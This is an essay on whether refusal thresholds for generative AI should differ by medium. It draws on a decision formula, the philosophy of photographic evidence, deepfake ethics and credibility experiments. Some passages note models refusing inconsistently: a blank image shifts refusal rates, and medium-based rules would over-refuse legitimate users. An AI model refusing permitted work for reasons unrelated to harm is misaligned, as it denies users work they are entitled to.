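# Should harm thresholds for AI outputs depend on the medium of the output?

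## What a harm threshold is, and how the medium could change it

Generative AI systems make text, still images, audio and video, and a user can often get the same content in any of the four. An output's medium is the form in which it reaches a person. Companies that build these systems must decide which outputs to refuse, restrict or label, and lawmakers have begun to make some of those decisions for them. A harm threshold is the level of expected harm above which an output is refused, restricted or labeled. People disagree about whether that level should be the same for a paragraph as for a video.

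A user might ask an AI system for a false report that a named politician took a bribe. The system could produce a short news story, a photorealistic image of the politician pocketing an envelope, an audio recording of the politician haggling over the price, or a video of the whole meeting with sound. The false accusation is the same in all four. Should the system treat requests for each of them alike?

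The video may be worse, but "worse" could mean that more people would believe it, that believing it would do more damage, or that it wrongs the politician in some way that a written lie does not. A little arithmetic helps to distinguish these claims.

### The arithmetic of refusing

Suppose an output is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful it does harm H, and if it is harmless it brings benefit B. Making it then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH, while refusing has a value of zero. Refusing is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

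**p > B / (B + H)**

The right-hand side is the cut-off. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor must decide whether to treat someone who may be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the original model, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. It says a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the good that treatment does a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing "treat" with "refuse" gives the formula above, but with the letters swapped, because the good of treatment corresponds to the harm that a refusal prevents, and the harm of treatment to the benefit lost when a system refuses a harmless request. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) treats the machine learning version of the problem as a matter of errors that carry different penalties.

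Suppose B = 1 and H = 9. The cut-off is then 1/10, or 0.10. If H rises to 19, the cut-off falls to 1/20, or 0.05. A request with a 7 percent chance of doing harm would be allowed in the first case but not in the second.

The medium is not a term in this formula, so it can matter only by changing p, H or B. Suppose the written bribe story has a p of 0.06 and the video a p of 0.15, with B and H the same for both. The cut-off is 0.10 for both, so the story passes and the video fails. If the video would also do more damage once people believed it, then H is higher and the cut-off for the video falls. Someone who wants "a stricter threshold for video" might mean either that video is more likely to fail the same cut-off or that it should have a lower one, and a developer could consistently accept the first and reject the second.

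B is easy to forget. With H still at 9, a B of 3 gives a cut-off of 0.25, so a more useful output can carry more risk. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on who gets access to generative AI and how, notes that some media suit some uses better, as text suits summaries. A film-maker planning a reconstruction would get little from a paragraph of text. Under a rule based only on the dangers of video, an AI would refuse that film-maker too often.

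Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula holds only if the probability and the outcomes are independent of each other. In their example, recurrent blood clots, the event that the treatment should prevent also defines the disease, so a careless analyst counts it twice. Realism, meaning how easily an output could be taken for a recording of something that happened, can be counted twice in the same way. Suppose a reviewer counts an output as harmful when it fools a large audience, so that p already reflects realism. If the reviewer also raises H because realistic videos are more likely to fool people, realism is counted twice and the cut-off comes out too low.

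The system could also label the video instead of refusing to make it. If a label cut the video's p from 0.15 to 0.08, p would be below the 0.10 threshold and the system could make the video. Whether a label can do that depends on how the output would cause harm.

The discussion so far concerns what a system ought to do, which may differ from what a given model does. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "refusal threshold" for a measured quantity: how readily a model refuses across two sets of requests, separated from how well it tells the two sets apart. Adding a blank image to a written request shifts this threshold. A blank image carries no information about p, H or B, so the formula can't justify the shift. The experiment concerns images as inputs rather than outputs, but it gives reason not to assume that a model's differences between media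 reflect anyone's judgement about harm.

### Five routes to harm

H lumps together some very different things. An output can do harm by at least five routes, and the medium bears differently on each.

The bribe report works mainly through **false belief**, so its effect depends on its credibility, which is how far people believe that what an output shows or reports took place. Credibility is different from realism. A dull written report may be entirely credible though nobody could take it for a recording, while a flawless video of a senator riding a dragon is realistic but not credible. A deepfake, which is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that appears to show a real person or event, is usually meant to be both. Its success depends partly on what it shows and partly on people's discernment, or how accurately they tell real items from fabricated ones. A picture of the envelope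 changing hands is a probative image, one that would be strong evidence for the claim beside it if it were authentic. An ordinary portrait of the politician proves nothing, but *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (Chandra, 2024) cites research in which a picture made the statement next to it seem truer.

Media can be synthetic without being false. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* contrasts an AI-made infographic that displays accurate data with a real photograph cropped to mislead. Fakes can also lead people to disbelieve genuine evidence. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician who was really filmed taking a bribe can claim the film is fake. The benefit of falsely calling genuine evidence fake is known as the liar's dividend. It builds up over many outputs, so it is very hard to assign to the H of any one of them.

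**Persuasion** is a change in attitude or behaviour that an output causes, whether or not anyone believes the output is authentic. An attack cartoon or a well-argued essay can persuade people. Realism may help, but it isn't required.

**Distress** doesn't require belief either. A viewer can know that a gory picture is invented and still feel sick. Chandra writes that people tend to respond more viscerally to images than to text online, which would raise H for images. But the only support is one citation to a journalism school, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

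A fourth route is the **violation of a depicted person**. The clearest case is the non-consensual intimate image, which is a real or synthetic sexual or nude image of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. A synthetic image wrongs the person even if every viewer knows it is fake. Chandra favours provenance tools, which tell viewers where an image came from, but concedes that they may do less against synthetic intimate images, because the risk that people believe the image is real is only part of the victim's problem.

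Last, an output can carry **usable instructions**. A method for making a weapon works because it is correct, and people can follow it whether it is typed, spoken or drawn. The LessWrong post *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation* quotes a warning from OpenAI that its 2025 image generator could, without controls, alter photographs to the detriment of the people in them or "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". These are unrelated routes to harm in the same medium, and the post's author admits to not having thought seriously about the second before. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a later test for it. OpenAI gave image models biology and cybersecurity questions designed for language models, had them draw their reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and graded only the answer. Neither of the two models reached the capability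 level OpenAI calls High in either field, but the company applied the biological safeguards for that level anyway.

How often each route leads to harm seems to vary by medium. Of the 499 publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), 219 involved text, 93 images, 76 video, 49 audio and 62 a combination. A prevalent cause of the text incidents was hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. For every other kind of output, the leading cause was malicious use. So a text incident may well begin with a user who meant no harm and believed a false statement, while a harmful image or voice more often comes from someone who intended to hurt others. Across all the incidents, most of the harm fell on people who had not been using the system.

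These counts aren't enough to calculate p, however, because incident databases don't record how many harmless images and paragraphs the same systems produced. Li and colleagues add that sensational cases such as deepfake impersonations probably reach the databases more often than duller ones.

### What a user gets from each kind of generator

A text generator produces words that the user can edit and send under any name. The words themselves don't suggest that a camera or microphone was present.

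OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that can make photorealistic images, transform images supplied by the user and reliably put legible text in images. Someone making the bribe picture can therefore start from a real photograph of the politician.

"Audio" covers two different products. One is a recording that the user can pass on, perhaps in somebody else's voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* listed unauthorised voice generation among the risks it evaluated in 2024, and called the risks of audio "novel". The other is a live conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen and respond continuously, and so can follow pauses and interruptions. A recording may deceive a third party, but a live voice first affects the person talking to it, so it may be more likely to cause harm through persuasion or distress. According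 to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), supported audio from these models has carried a watermark that software can detect since July 31, 2026.

AI-generated video now usually comes with sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a model with synchronised dialogue and effects, though the company withdrew the Sora product in April 2026. In November 2026 the Chinese laboratory Sand.ai released MAGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* that it makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with dialogue, effects and music in one pass. Users can give it up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model meant to eventually create anything from any input, starting with video.

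The four media overlap. A video can contain speech, an image can contain a page of text, and a voice can read out a recipe. Any rule that depends on the medium therefore has to specify which threshold applies to a picture of a paragraph.

### Four positions

**Topic limits** set one line for each subject and apply it to every medium, so nobody can get around them by asking for a drawing instead of a paragraph. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) comes close to this, with a single list of 25 types of harmful content for all media. Enforcement still takes different tools because, as the framework notes, finding a hateful slogan inside an image requires computer vision, while finding it in text does not. However, a topic alone does not determine p, H or B. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) calls simple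 topic-based refusal insufficient in cybersecurity, where the same help can serve an attacker or a defender. The paper is not about media, but its objection also applies to topic limits that cover every medium.

**Medium limits** give text, images, audio and video separate rules. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that produce both text and images, has a separate list of hazards for each, and its image list includes forgery and the misuse of a person's likeness. *Beyond Release* holds that different media need different monitoring, and that images lend themselves more to non-consensual intimate content. Medium limits are practical because it is always clear whether software is producing a paragraph or a video. They use the medium as a proxy for p and H, and how good a proxy it is remains an open question. Some philosophers would say the medium is more than a proxy, because recordings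 have a special standing as evidence.

**Realism limits** are strict with anything that could pass for a recording, such as a photorealistic picture or a cloned voice, and looser with the rest, such as a cartoon or a plainly robotic voice. Chandra expects more photorealistic generators to do more harm, and OpenAI said the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes. This approach fits false belief well, but it fits the other four routes much less well.

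Under **route limits**, the standard applied to an output depends on how that particular output would hurt someone. This position is the closest of the four to the formula. It also takes the most work, because a person or system has to judge each request. Two reviewers may judge the same request differently.

The positions lead to different answers when the same scene appears in three versions. Suppose the scene is the politician taking the bribe, the topic rule forbids false accusations against real people, and the medium rule is stricter for images than for text.

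| Position | Photorealistic image | Cartoon | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic limits | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Medium limits | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Realism limits | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Route limits | Refuse | Allow if plainly satire | Refuse if written as news, allow if plainly fiction |

Everyone refuses the photorealistic image, so it doesn't help show who is right. Medium limits and realism limits lead to different decisions about the cartoon. The written account is harder for realism limits to handle, because no reader would mistake a news story for a recording, but many might believe it. A forged transcript or bank statement is harder still, because it is text that imitates a record.

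The positions divide differently depending on what the picture shows. If it is a sexual picture of a real, identifiable person who never agreed to it, realism limits still allow the cartoon, while route limits probably prohibit it, because the violation doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. If it shows how to assemble a weapon, realism doesn't matter, because a crude line drawing with the right measurements is more dangerous than a photograph with the wrong ones. In that case, topic limits and route limits both prohibit any version that someone could follow. A developer could also combine positions, for example by using topic limits for instructions and realism limits for fabricated news events.

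## Arguments about whether recordings deserve special treatment

A rule that treats a photorealistic picture more strictly than a paragraph making the same accusation needs some defence. The usual defence is that photographs, audio and video give people a kind of evidence that words don't, so fake recordings damage a source of evidence that written lies don't. Philosophers were arguing about whether recordings provide a distinct kind of evidence decades before deepfakes existed.

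### Photographs and sketches

Suppose a camera photographs the politician's meeting and a witness later sketches it. If the witness wrongly believes that an envelope changed hands, the sketch will show an envelope, but the photograph will show one only if it was in front of the lens.

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, concluded from this difference that someone looking at a photograph of a dead relative literally sees the relative. Cohen and Meskin set out his reasoning in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. How a photograph looks depends on the scene, so if an ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, the picture would have been different, whatever anyone believed. Things that people confuse in photographs usually do look alike, as in ordinary vision. Mirrors and telescopes have the same features, and we say that we see things through them.

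Few philosophers agreed. Edwin Martin objected that earthquakes produce seismograms just as mechanically, yet nobody sees an earthquake through one. Walton replied in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Cohen and Meskin object that seeing a thing requires a process that carries information about where it is in relation to you, which photographs don't provide. The image in a mirror changes when the object moves relative to the viewer, but a photograph of your grandmother looks the same wherever you carry it.

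A photograph, like a seismogram, can be good evidence without being a window. Cohen and Meskin argue instead that a photograph is valuable because it gives information about how a thing looked without giving any about where it is, which is useful when the thing is far away or long gone. An accurate portrait does this too, but viewers trust it less because they recognise it only as a portrait and know that portraits can mislead, whereas they believe that photographs in general are accurate. The special standing of photographs therefore comes from human psychology and the history of how people have used them, and it could have turned out otherwise.

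Like the sketch, an AI-made picture of the bribe fails Walton's test, because its contents depend on what the user asked for and not on an actual scene. Viewers will still group it with photographs. On Cohen and Meskin's account, this mistake leads them to give it more weight as evidence than it deserves, which seems like a good argument for limits on realism.

The argument applies to more than realistic media, though. Cohen and Meskin accept that bird-watchers may give illustrations in field guides the same sort of weight as photographs, because those drawings also belong to a recognisable type that people trust. A forged bank statement exploits the same kind of trust. Their account therefore supports strictness with anything that imitates a trusted kind of record.

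### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, shifted the argument from single pictures to how a whole society learns things. People learn most of what they know about the world from what others tell them. They can reasonably rely on it because speakers have reasons to be sincere and well informed, including the possibility that a recording might contradict them.

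Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the investigation. In 2018 a Japanese finance official denied harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. Rini thinks it matters more that the possibility of being recorded deters people from lying. When Donald Trump hinted in 2017 that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, and then admitted that he had none, many observers took the episode as support for Comey. Comey knew that presidents had secretly taped people before, so he had a strong reason to tell the truth.

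The next premise is that recordings can do this job only because they are a different kind of evidence from testimony, closer to seeing for oneself. If people come to treat a video as one more person's word, it can no longer settle a dispute between people whose accounts conflict. Rini expects that to happen through "backstop crises," in which a damaging recording emerges, its subject calls it a deepfake, and people argue for weeks without settling whether it is real. Each crisis makes the public doubt the next recording too, even if no one has believed a fake. She concludes that speakers will gradually lose a reason to be honest, and listeners will lose a reason to trust them.

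Why didn't Photoshop already do this? People have known for decades that photographs can lie, and Rini gives four reasons to expect worse from fake audio and video:

- Recordings grip people more than still pictures do.
- A faker can quickly answer a challenge. In 2016 Trump's campaign said no camera had caught its manager grabbing a reporter, and journalists found two videos from different angles. They were convincing because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight.
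- Machine learning allows fakers to flood the public with conflicting videos, as they already did with written fake news.
- People use video to check photographs. When a strange picture of Joe Biden and his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist went looking for the footage.

The middle two no longer distinguish video from photographs, since current systems produce photorealistic stills at least as fast. The last one might, because if people check text against photographs and photographs against video, a fake video removes the final check. That would justify a stricter limit for video than for images. But this checking works only while video is harder to fake than a photograph, and that gap has narrowed a great deal since 2020.

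Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, doubts that recordings ever kept people honest as much as Rini believes. In his example, a man called Adam leaves a voicemail claiming to be at the office when he is in a bar. The lie is recorded, but a casual acquaintance has no reason to investigate, so being recorded hardly deters him. If the police stop Adam as he drives away, he may well tell the truth, but mostly because they have powers to find out and he could face legal penalties. Sorell concludes that recordings matter when testimony is disputed, as in a trial or a newspaper investigation, but not in everyday conversation.

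Sorell also denies that recordings are the last line of defence. Millions of people watched the attack on the US Capitol live on television on 6 January 2021, and millions later denied or explained away what the footage showed. He asks what more harm deepfakes could do to such an audience. He adds that a backstop crisis needs a large public paying attention to the same thing, as Americans did in 1974, and that today's audience is split among many outlets. In his view, deepfakes are one source of misinformation among others, and whether they do major harm depends on timing, reach and a receptive audience.

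The Capitol example also supports Rini. Sorell himself says that the attack led to criminal charges, with recordings as corroboration, so the recordings were useful in court even though partisans went on believing what they liked. Sorell has good grounds for saying that recordings act as a check on fewer people than Rini supposes, but those people include defendants and public officials.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues against the premise that watching a recording is like seeing for oneself. He compares cameras to thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even if she doesn't know who they are. Similarly, someone who believes a news photograph relies on a practice in which photographers and editors punish faking. If trust in recordings has always depended on people, deepfakes make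 that practice less reliable to some degree, but they can't turn recordings into a different kind of evidence.

His evidence comes from the history of photography. In 1869, after the photographer William Mumler sold pictures of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as murderers, replaced their heads with those of real communards, and labelled the results with dates and names. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Newspapers largely stopped faking photographs, mainly because press photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and made "faker" an insult. Better cameras had little to do with the change.

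Habgood-Coote also wrote that most deepfakes were laborious to make and easy to spot, which was reasonable in early 2023 but is wrong now. His history doesn't depend on that claim, but the hope he draws from it partly does. Newspapers could enforce norms against faking by sacking photographers, but nobody can sack an anonymous user with a video generator. Those norms now have to be applied elsewhere, and the companies that make the generators are an obvious place. Habgood-Coote similarly suggests that removing open-source deepfake tools might be cheaper and more effective than detecting their products. Someone who rejects Rini's theory of recordings can therefore still want strict limits on fake ones.

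### How much a video tells its viewer

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, reaches a conclusion like Rini's without claiming that video is a kind of seeing. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals, in which a signal carries information about something by changing how probable it is. He argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that before any video appears there is a 10 percent chance that the politician took the bribe. If he took it, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of it will surface. If he didn't, the chance that a video will surface anyway is 1 percent, because fakes are difficult. Given a video, the probability that he took the bribe is:

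**(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85**

If fakes become easier to make and the rate at which false videos surface rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, the same video raises the probability from 0.10 to only 0.36. If false videos surface as often as true ones, at 50 percent, the probability stays at 0.10 and the video provides no evidence. Skyrms measures the information as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Across the three cases, the information falls from about 3.1 bits to 1.8 and then to zero. Fallis says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that videos would at that point be "no more probative, than a drawing".

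Even a viewer who knows all the rates and adjusts her beliefs perfectly learns less from the video in this example than she used to.

In an interview with Northeastern University, Fallis says that deepfakes cause false beliefs, prevent true ones, and can leave people with true beliefs that they aren't justified in holding. In the last case, a viewer who believes a genuine video may be right only by luck, since she would have believed a fake just as readily. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that fakes can destroy knowledge in this way even when they leave true beliefs intact, and that the danger lies in how prone an environment is to contain fakes. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, adds that any loss of trust weakens the justification that videos as a whole provide.

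Sorell replies to Fallis that there is no single pool of videos for deepfakes to poison. A documentary might use a deepfaked Franklin Roosevelt to act out things Roosevelt really did, and thousands of copies would mislead nobody. Deepfakes of a minor Moldovan television actor make no difference to a viewer in London who has never heard of him. So the 1 percent in the sum above differs between a broadcaster's footage and a clip from a stranger, and a labelled reconstruction doesn't raise it at all. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, likewise grant that deepfakes produce more false positives but argue that the threat may be negligible.

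These replies limit Fallis's argument without refuting it. If unlabelled fakes of politicians become common on the sites where people follow politics, people can learn less from videos of politicians there. The size of this loss is an empirical question, and no philosopher in this debate has measured it.

### What this does to the threshold

The formula for refusing assumed that an output which turns out harmless costs nothing. If Rini and Fallis are right, a convincing fake recording slightly damages everyone's use of recordings even when nothing else goes wrong. Call that cost t. Making the output then has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH − t, and refusing is better when:

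**p > (B − t) / (B + H)**

With B = 1, H = 9 and t = 0.2, the cut-off falls from 0.10 to 0.08. This is the best argument for giving realistic media a lower cut-off, rather than saying that they fail the same one more often. It works only if the reviewer hasn't already included the damage to trust in H.

False text probably also reduces trust in other text of its kind. Fake reviews make people trust reviews less, and Rini models a flood of fake videos on the earlier flood of fake news stories. The defensible claim is that fake recordings damage trust more, because people trust recordings more to begin with and use them to settle arguments about what somebody wrote or said.

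Any one fake does very little damage to trust, but a threshold applies to millions of outputs, so a developer should compare the total damage with the total benefit. That comparison can also be a reason to reject strict limits, because realistic images and videos have a great many harmless uses.

High quality is a poor guide to which outputs do the most damage to trust in recordings. Sorell's example is the recording that the actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez made of the film producer Harvey Weinstein with a hidden microphone. Its poor sound makes it more convincing, because people expect a secret recording to sound like that. A muffled fake of the politician haggling over his bribe could therefore do more damage than a well-lit one, and a developer that measured realism by sharpness would misjudge which was more harmful.

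Fallis's arithmetic implies that further fakes do much less damage once few people trust recordings. When the chance of a false video rises from 1 percent to 2, the probability that the bribe happened, given a video of it, drops from 0.85 to 0.74, or eleven percentage points. When the chance rises from 30 percent to 31, the probability drops from 0.156 to 0.152, less than half a point. If the warnings come true, t therefore shrinks towards zero and the cut-off returns to 0.10, so a developer who accepts the evidential argument today may have to abandon it later.

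There are some reasons to think recordings would keep some of their value even if people stopped trusting them. People can distrust accurate recordings. Cohen and Meskin's *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a reply to Dan Cavedon-Taylor, discusses a world whose inhabitants take photographs but don't treat them as sources of information. Cohen and Meskin agree that the photographs would still have some value there, but informants whom people can recognise as truthful are worth more than informants they can't classify. The pictures in such a world are still accurate, so trust could return. Trust in press photography did return after decades of faking, though a steady supply of new fakes would delay a second recovery.

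People also don't lose trust in all recordings at once. They may stop believing anonymous clips while judges still rely on security footage whose history they can trace. Another anonymous fake then does almost no further damage to trust, while one that imitates a security camera or a broadcaster's live feed still does some.

To readers who think people should never have trusted recordings so much, Rini replies that even if life without that trust would be fine, the transition would be painful because nobody alive has practice living that way. People may become gullible or paranoid. This is a good reason to slow the loss of trust, but it no longer applies once the trust is gone.

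The evidential argument therefore supports stricter treatment only for outputs that imitate the kinds of recordings people still rely on. Those kinds will change, so the argument doesn't support a permanent rule against realistic video as such. Only experiments can settle the separate question of whether audiences believe a video more than a written report.

### Wrongs that don't depend on deception

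In early 2018, a user of a Reddit forum for deepfakes requested a fake gay video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, whom the post linked to the reported killing of gay men there. "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done," the user wrote in the post, which Rini reprints. Nobody seems to have made the video. But if the user was right about its effect, neither Rini's argument nor Fallis's accounts for the damage it would have done to Kadyrov.

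Philosophers have pressed this point hardest in the case of pornography. Habgood-Coote observes that viewers can usually work out that a famous actress didn't appear in a pornographic film, so deceiving them can't be the main harm. In his view, deepfake pornography spreads the idea that women are interchangeable, with faces and bodies that anyone may swap around. That describes a harm to women as a group, but leaves open how the woman depicted is harmed.

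In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), which Sorell quotes, de Ruiter argues that deepfakes are wrong when they use digital data of a person's face or voice to portray that person in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She thinks people should have a moral right against the manipulation of hyper-realistic digital representations of their face and voice, because these are closely tied to identity.

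Sorell accepts de Ruiter's principle for pornography and for a fake video of an honest official taking cash. But he objects that it also condemns satire, since few politicians are willing to be mocked. It would also protect a secret blackmailer, who would surely be unwilling to appear as one, even though nobody is entitled to a better reputation than they deserve. Sorell would allow a deepfake of the blackmailer's typical conduct if the maker presented it as typical conduct and not as footage of an event. Both objections concern public conduct, so they leave the principle largely intact for sexual images.

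In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), Öhman starts from a puzzle. Many people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of somebody without consent, even for private viewing, but many also think a private sexual fantasy about the same person is permissible. If the video never leaves the maker's computer, it is hard to say how the two differ. Öhman proposes looking at each practice as a whole instead of comparing one video with one fantasy. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly depicts women and helps sustain their unequal position, and he argues that private fantasies play no such role.

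Story and Jenkins, in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), focus on distribution. They hold that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, based on an interest in controlling their own relationships. Spreading a deliberately false depiction of someone without their consent violates this right. They think deepfakes are especially worrying because viewers find them hard to doubt, a quality they call immediacy. On their account, realism makes the wrong worse but isn't necessary for it.

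These theories agree about a realistic sexual video that someone posts online. They come apart on the cases a developer has to decide:

- **Private use.** De Ruiter's principle makes no exception for a video that nobody else sees. Öhman would condemn it as part of a harmful practice. Story and Jenkins find private creation and viewing worrying but doubt that it is wrong in itself.
- **Drawings.** A pencil drawing from memory uses no digital data and isn't hyper-realistic, so it falls outside de Ruiter's right as she states it. Story and Jenkins's right could cover a drawing that somebody distributes, though less seriously, because viewers can doubt it more easily. For Öhman's argument it would matter whether such drawings had come to play the same social role as deepfakes.
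- **Written fantasy.** A sexual story about a real person uses neither face nor voice, and de Ruiter's principle again doesn't reach it. Kept private, it is close to the fantasies that Öhman's puzzle takes to be permissible. Once its author publishes it under the person's name, it starts to look like tampering with a social identity.

The value of p depends on which view of private use one takes. If the portrayal itself is the wrong, as de Ruiter holds, then p is close to 1 for every sexual image that a user requests of a real person without consent, and almost any cut-off rules the image out. If the wrong lies in distribution, p is roughly the chance that the user will share the image. With a cut-off of 0.10, the system could accept a promise of privacy only if it had reason to think that fewer than one such user in ten would break it, and it rarely has any way to tell. Most developers would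 therefore refuse the image under either theory. The theories differ on the written story, so a developer who wants a rule for it has to choose between them.

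## Experiments that give the same false claim as text, audio and video

The p values in the bribe example, 0.06 for a written story and 0.15 for a video of the same bribe, were not based on data. They look natural because most people expect a video to convince a bigger share of its audience than a paragraph would. Researchers can test that expectation by producing one false claim in several media and showing each version to a different group.

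Communication researchers call this expectation the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat whatever seems real as credible. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a prediction that people will trust audio and video more than text because audio and video resemble the world more closely. If that resemblance is what convinces people, an animated cartoon of the bribe would be no more convincing for being a video, and a policy that limits realism makes more sense than one that limits video.

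### Three rumours on WhatsApp

False rumours on WhatsApp, some of them spread as doctored videos, have led to lynchings in India. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) tested whether people would react as strongly to such rumours as text or audio. They chose three false stories already circulating as videos. In one, a man feeds plastic sheets into a machine and what looks like rice comes out. In another, villagers strip a man posing as a clothes salesman, find weapons taped to his body and declare him a terrorist, though he was apparently a jilted lover planning to harm his ex-girlfriend. The third shows the politician Arvind Kejriwal asking for votes, with the sound slowed down so that he seems drunk. Interviewers showed 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna one story each on a phone, as video, audio or text.

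People who saw a video rated the story's credibility at 4.6 out of 7 on average, against 3.9 for both audio and text. When interviewers asked outright, 58 percent of the video group thought the story was real, compared with 48 percent for audio and 33 percent for text. A gap that large could change a decision. Suppose the chance of harm is proportional to the share of people who believe the claim. If the written bribe story has a p of 0.06, the video would then have a p of 0.06 × 58/33, or about 0.105, which is just over the cut-off of 0.10.

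But video had the advantage only among people who didn't care much about the topic of the story, and perceived realism explained that advantage. People who thought the topic was important rated text and audio higher. The experiment was also small, with about 20 people for each version of each story.

These videos weren't deepfakes either, so a suspicious viewer had no badly synthesised face to notice. The villagers did find weapons on the man, and the only false part was the claim that he was a terrorist.

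### A fake scandal for Elizabeth Warren

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made their own fakes with a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. According to an early draft quoted by Nieman Lab, the impersonator performed in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos, and the researchers modelled her lines on real occasions when an open microphone had embarrassed a Democrat. Digital Content Next lists five invented scandals, including one in which Warren calls Joe Biden a paedophile and another in which she goes back on her position on student debt.

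In the autumn of 2020, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real political news. Some saw one of the scandals in the feed, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comic skit that made clear the speaker was an impersonator. Others saw a real attack advertisement or nothing extra. According to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a release from Lucas's university, WashU, the video deceived 42 percent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent. The early draft gave rates of 47 percent for video, 48 for audio and 43 for text. In both versions, the differences between media were not statistically significant.

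The experiment could have missed a small advantage for video, but not one close to the 25-point gap between video and text in India. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 950 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two of them was about four and a half percentage points.

The skit is a baseline for belief in the deepfake. In the early draft, 30 percent of the people who saw the skit thought the scandal was probably real, even though they could see the impersonator. Much of the belief in the deepfake may therefore have had little to do with how real the video looked.

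In a follow-up task, the same respondents tried to tell deepfakes from genuine clips in a feed of eight news videos. Only 21 percent correctly identified a short deepfake in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent spotted one in which Donald Trump announces his resignation. These two fakes in the same medium differed by 68 percentage points, whereas the media in the first experiment differed by two. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Even so, what a fake shows is a far better guide to whether people will believe it than whether it is a video. Dull fakes may also be riskier than sensational ones, which is a problem for developers whose reviewers look mainly for sensational requests.

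### Why the two results differ

American voters in an election year probably cared about Warren, so they may have resembled the more interested half of the Indian sample, for whom video had no advantage. Deepfakes from 2020 also had visible flaws. Another difference is that all of the Warren scandals consist of things she says. A headline can report a remark almost completely, so a video of her saying it adds little except her face and voice. Video adds more when it shows something a headline can't reproduce, like the sight of a man with weapons taped to his body. The medium should therefore matter more when the evidence is something people see happen, such as an envelope changing hands in the bribe.

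Other experiments are similarly divided, though they measure different things. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fakes that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos did substantial damage to reputations and the text-only fakes did not. This result concerns attitudes, and people can think worse of a politician without believing the video. Murphy, Ching and colleagues, in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, had a first-year undergraduate quickly make political deepfakes with easily available online tools, then compared them with the same misinformation as text and as synthetic audio. The deepfakes planted false memories among the 443 participants, but according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, they may have worked no better than plain text.

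None of the experiments that compare media this way included a still image. Developers who want to know whether a photorealistic picture of a bribe is more convincing than a paragraph describing it have to guess from the results for video.

### Believing a fake and spotting one

The Warren feed experiment measured belief in a fake. Many other experiments measure discernment, for which participants have to judge genuine items as well. People can be better at telling real from fake with videos than with transcripts, and still believe fake videos more often. Suppose they accept as real 60 percent of genuine transcripts and 50 percent of fake ones, but 90 percent of genuine videos and 60 percent of fake ones. With equal numbers of genuine and fake items, they judge 55 percent of transcripts and 65 percent of videos correctly. A developer deciding whether to make a fake should care mainly about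 how many people will accept it.

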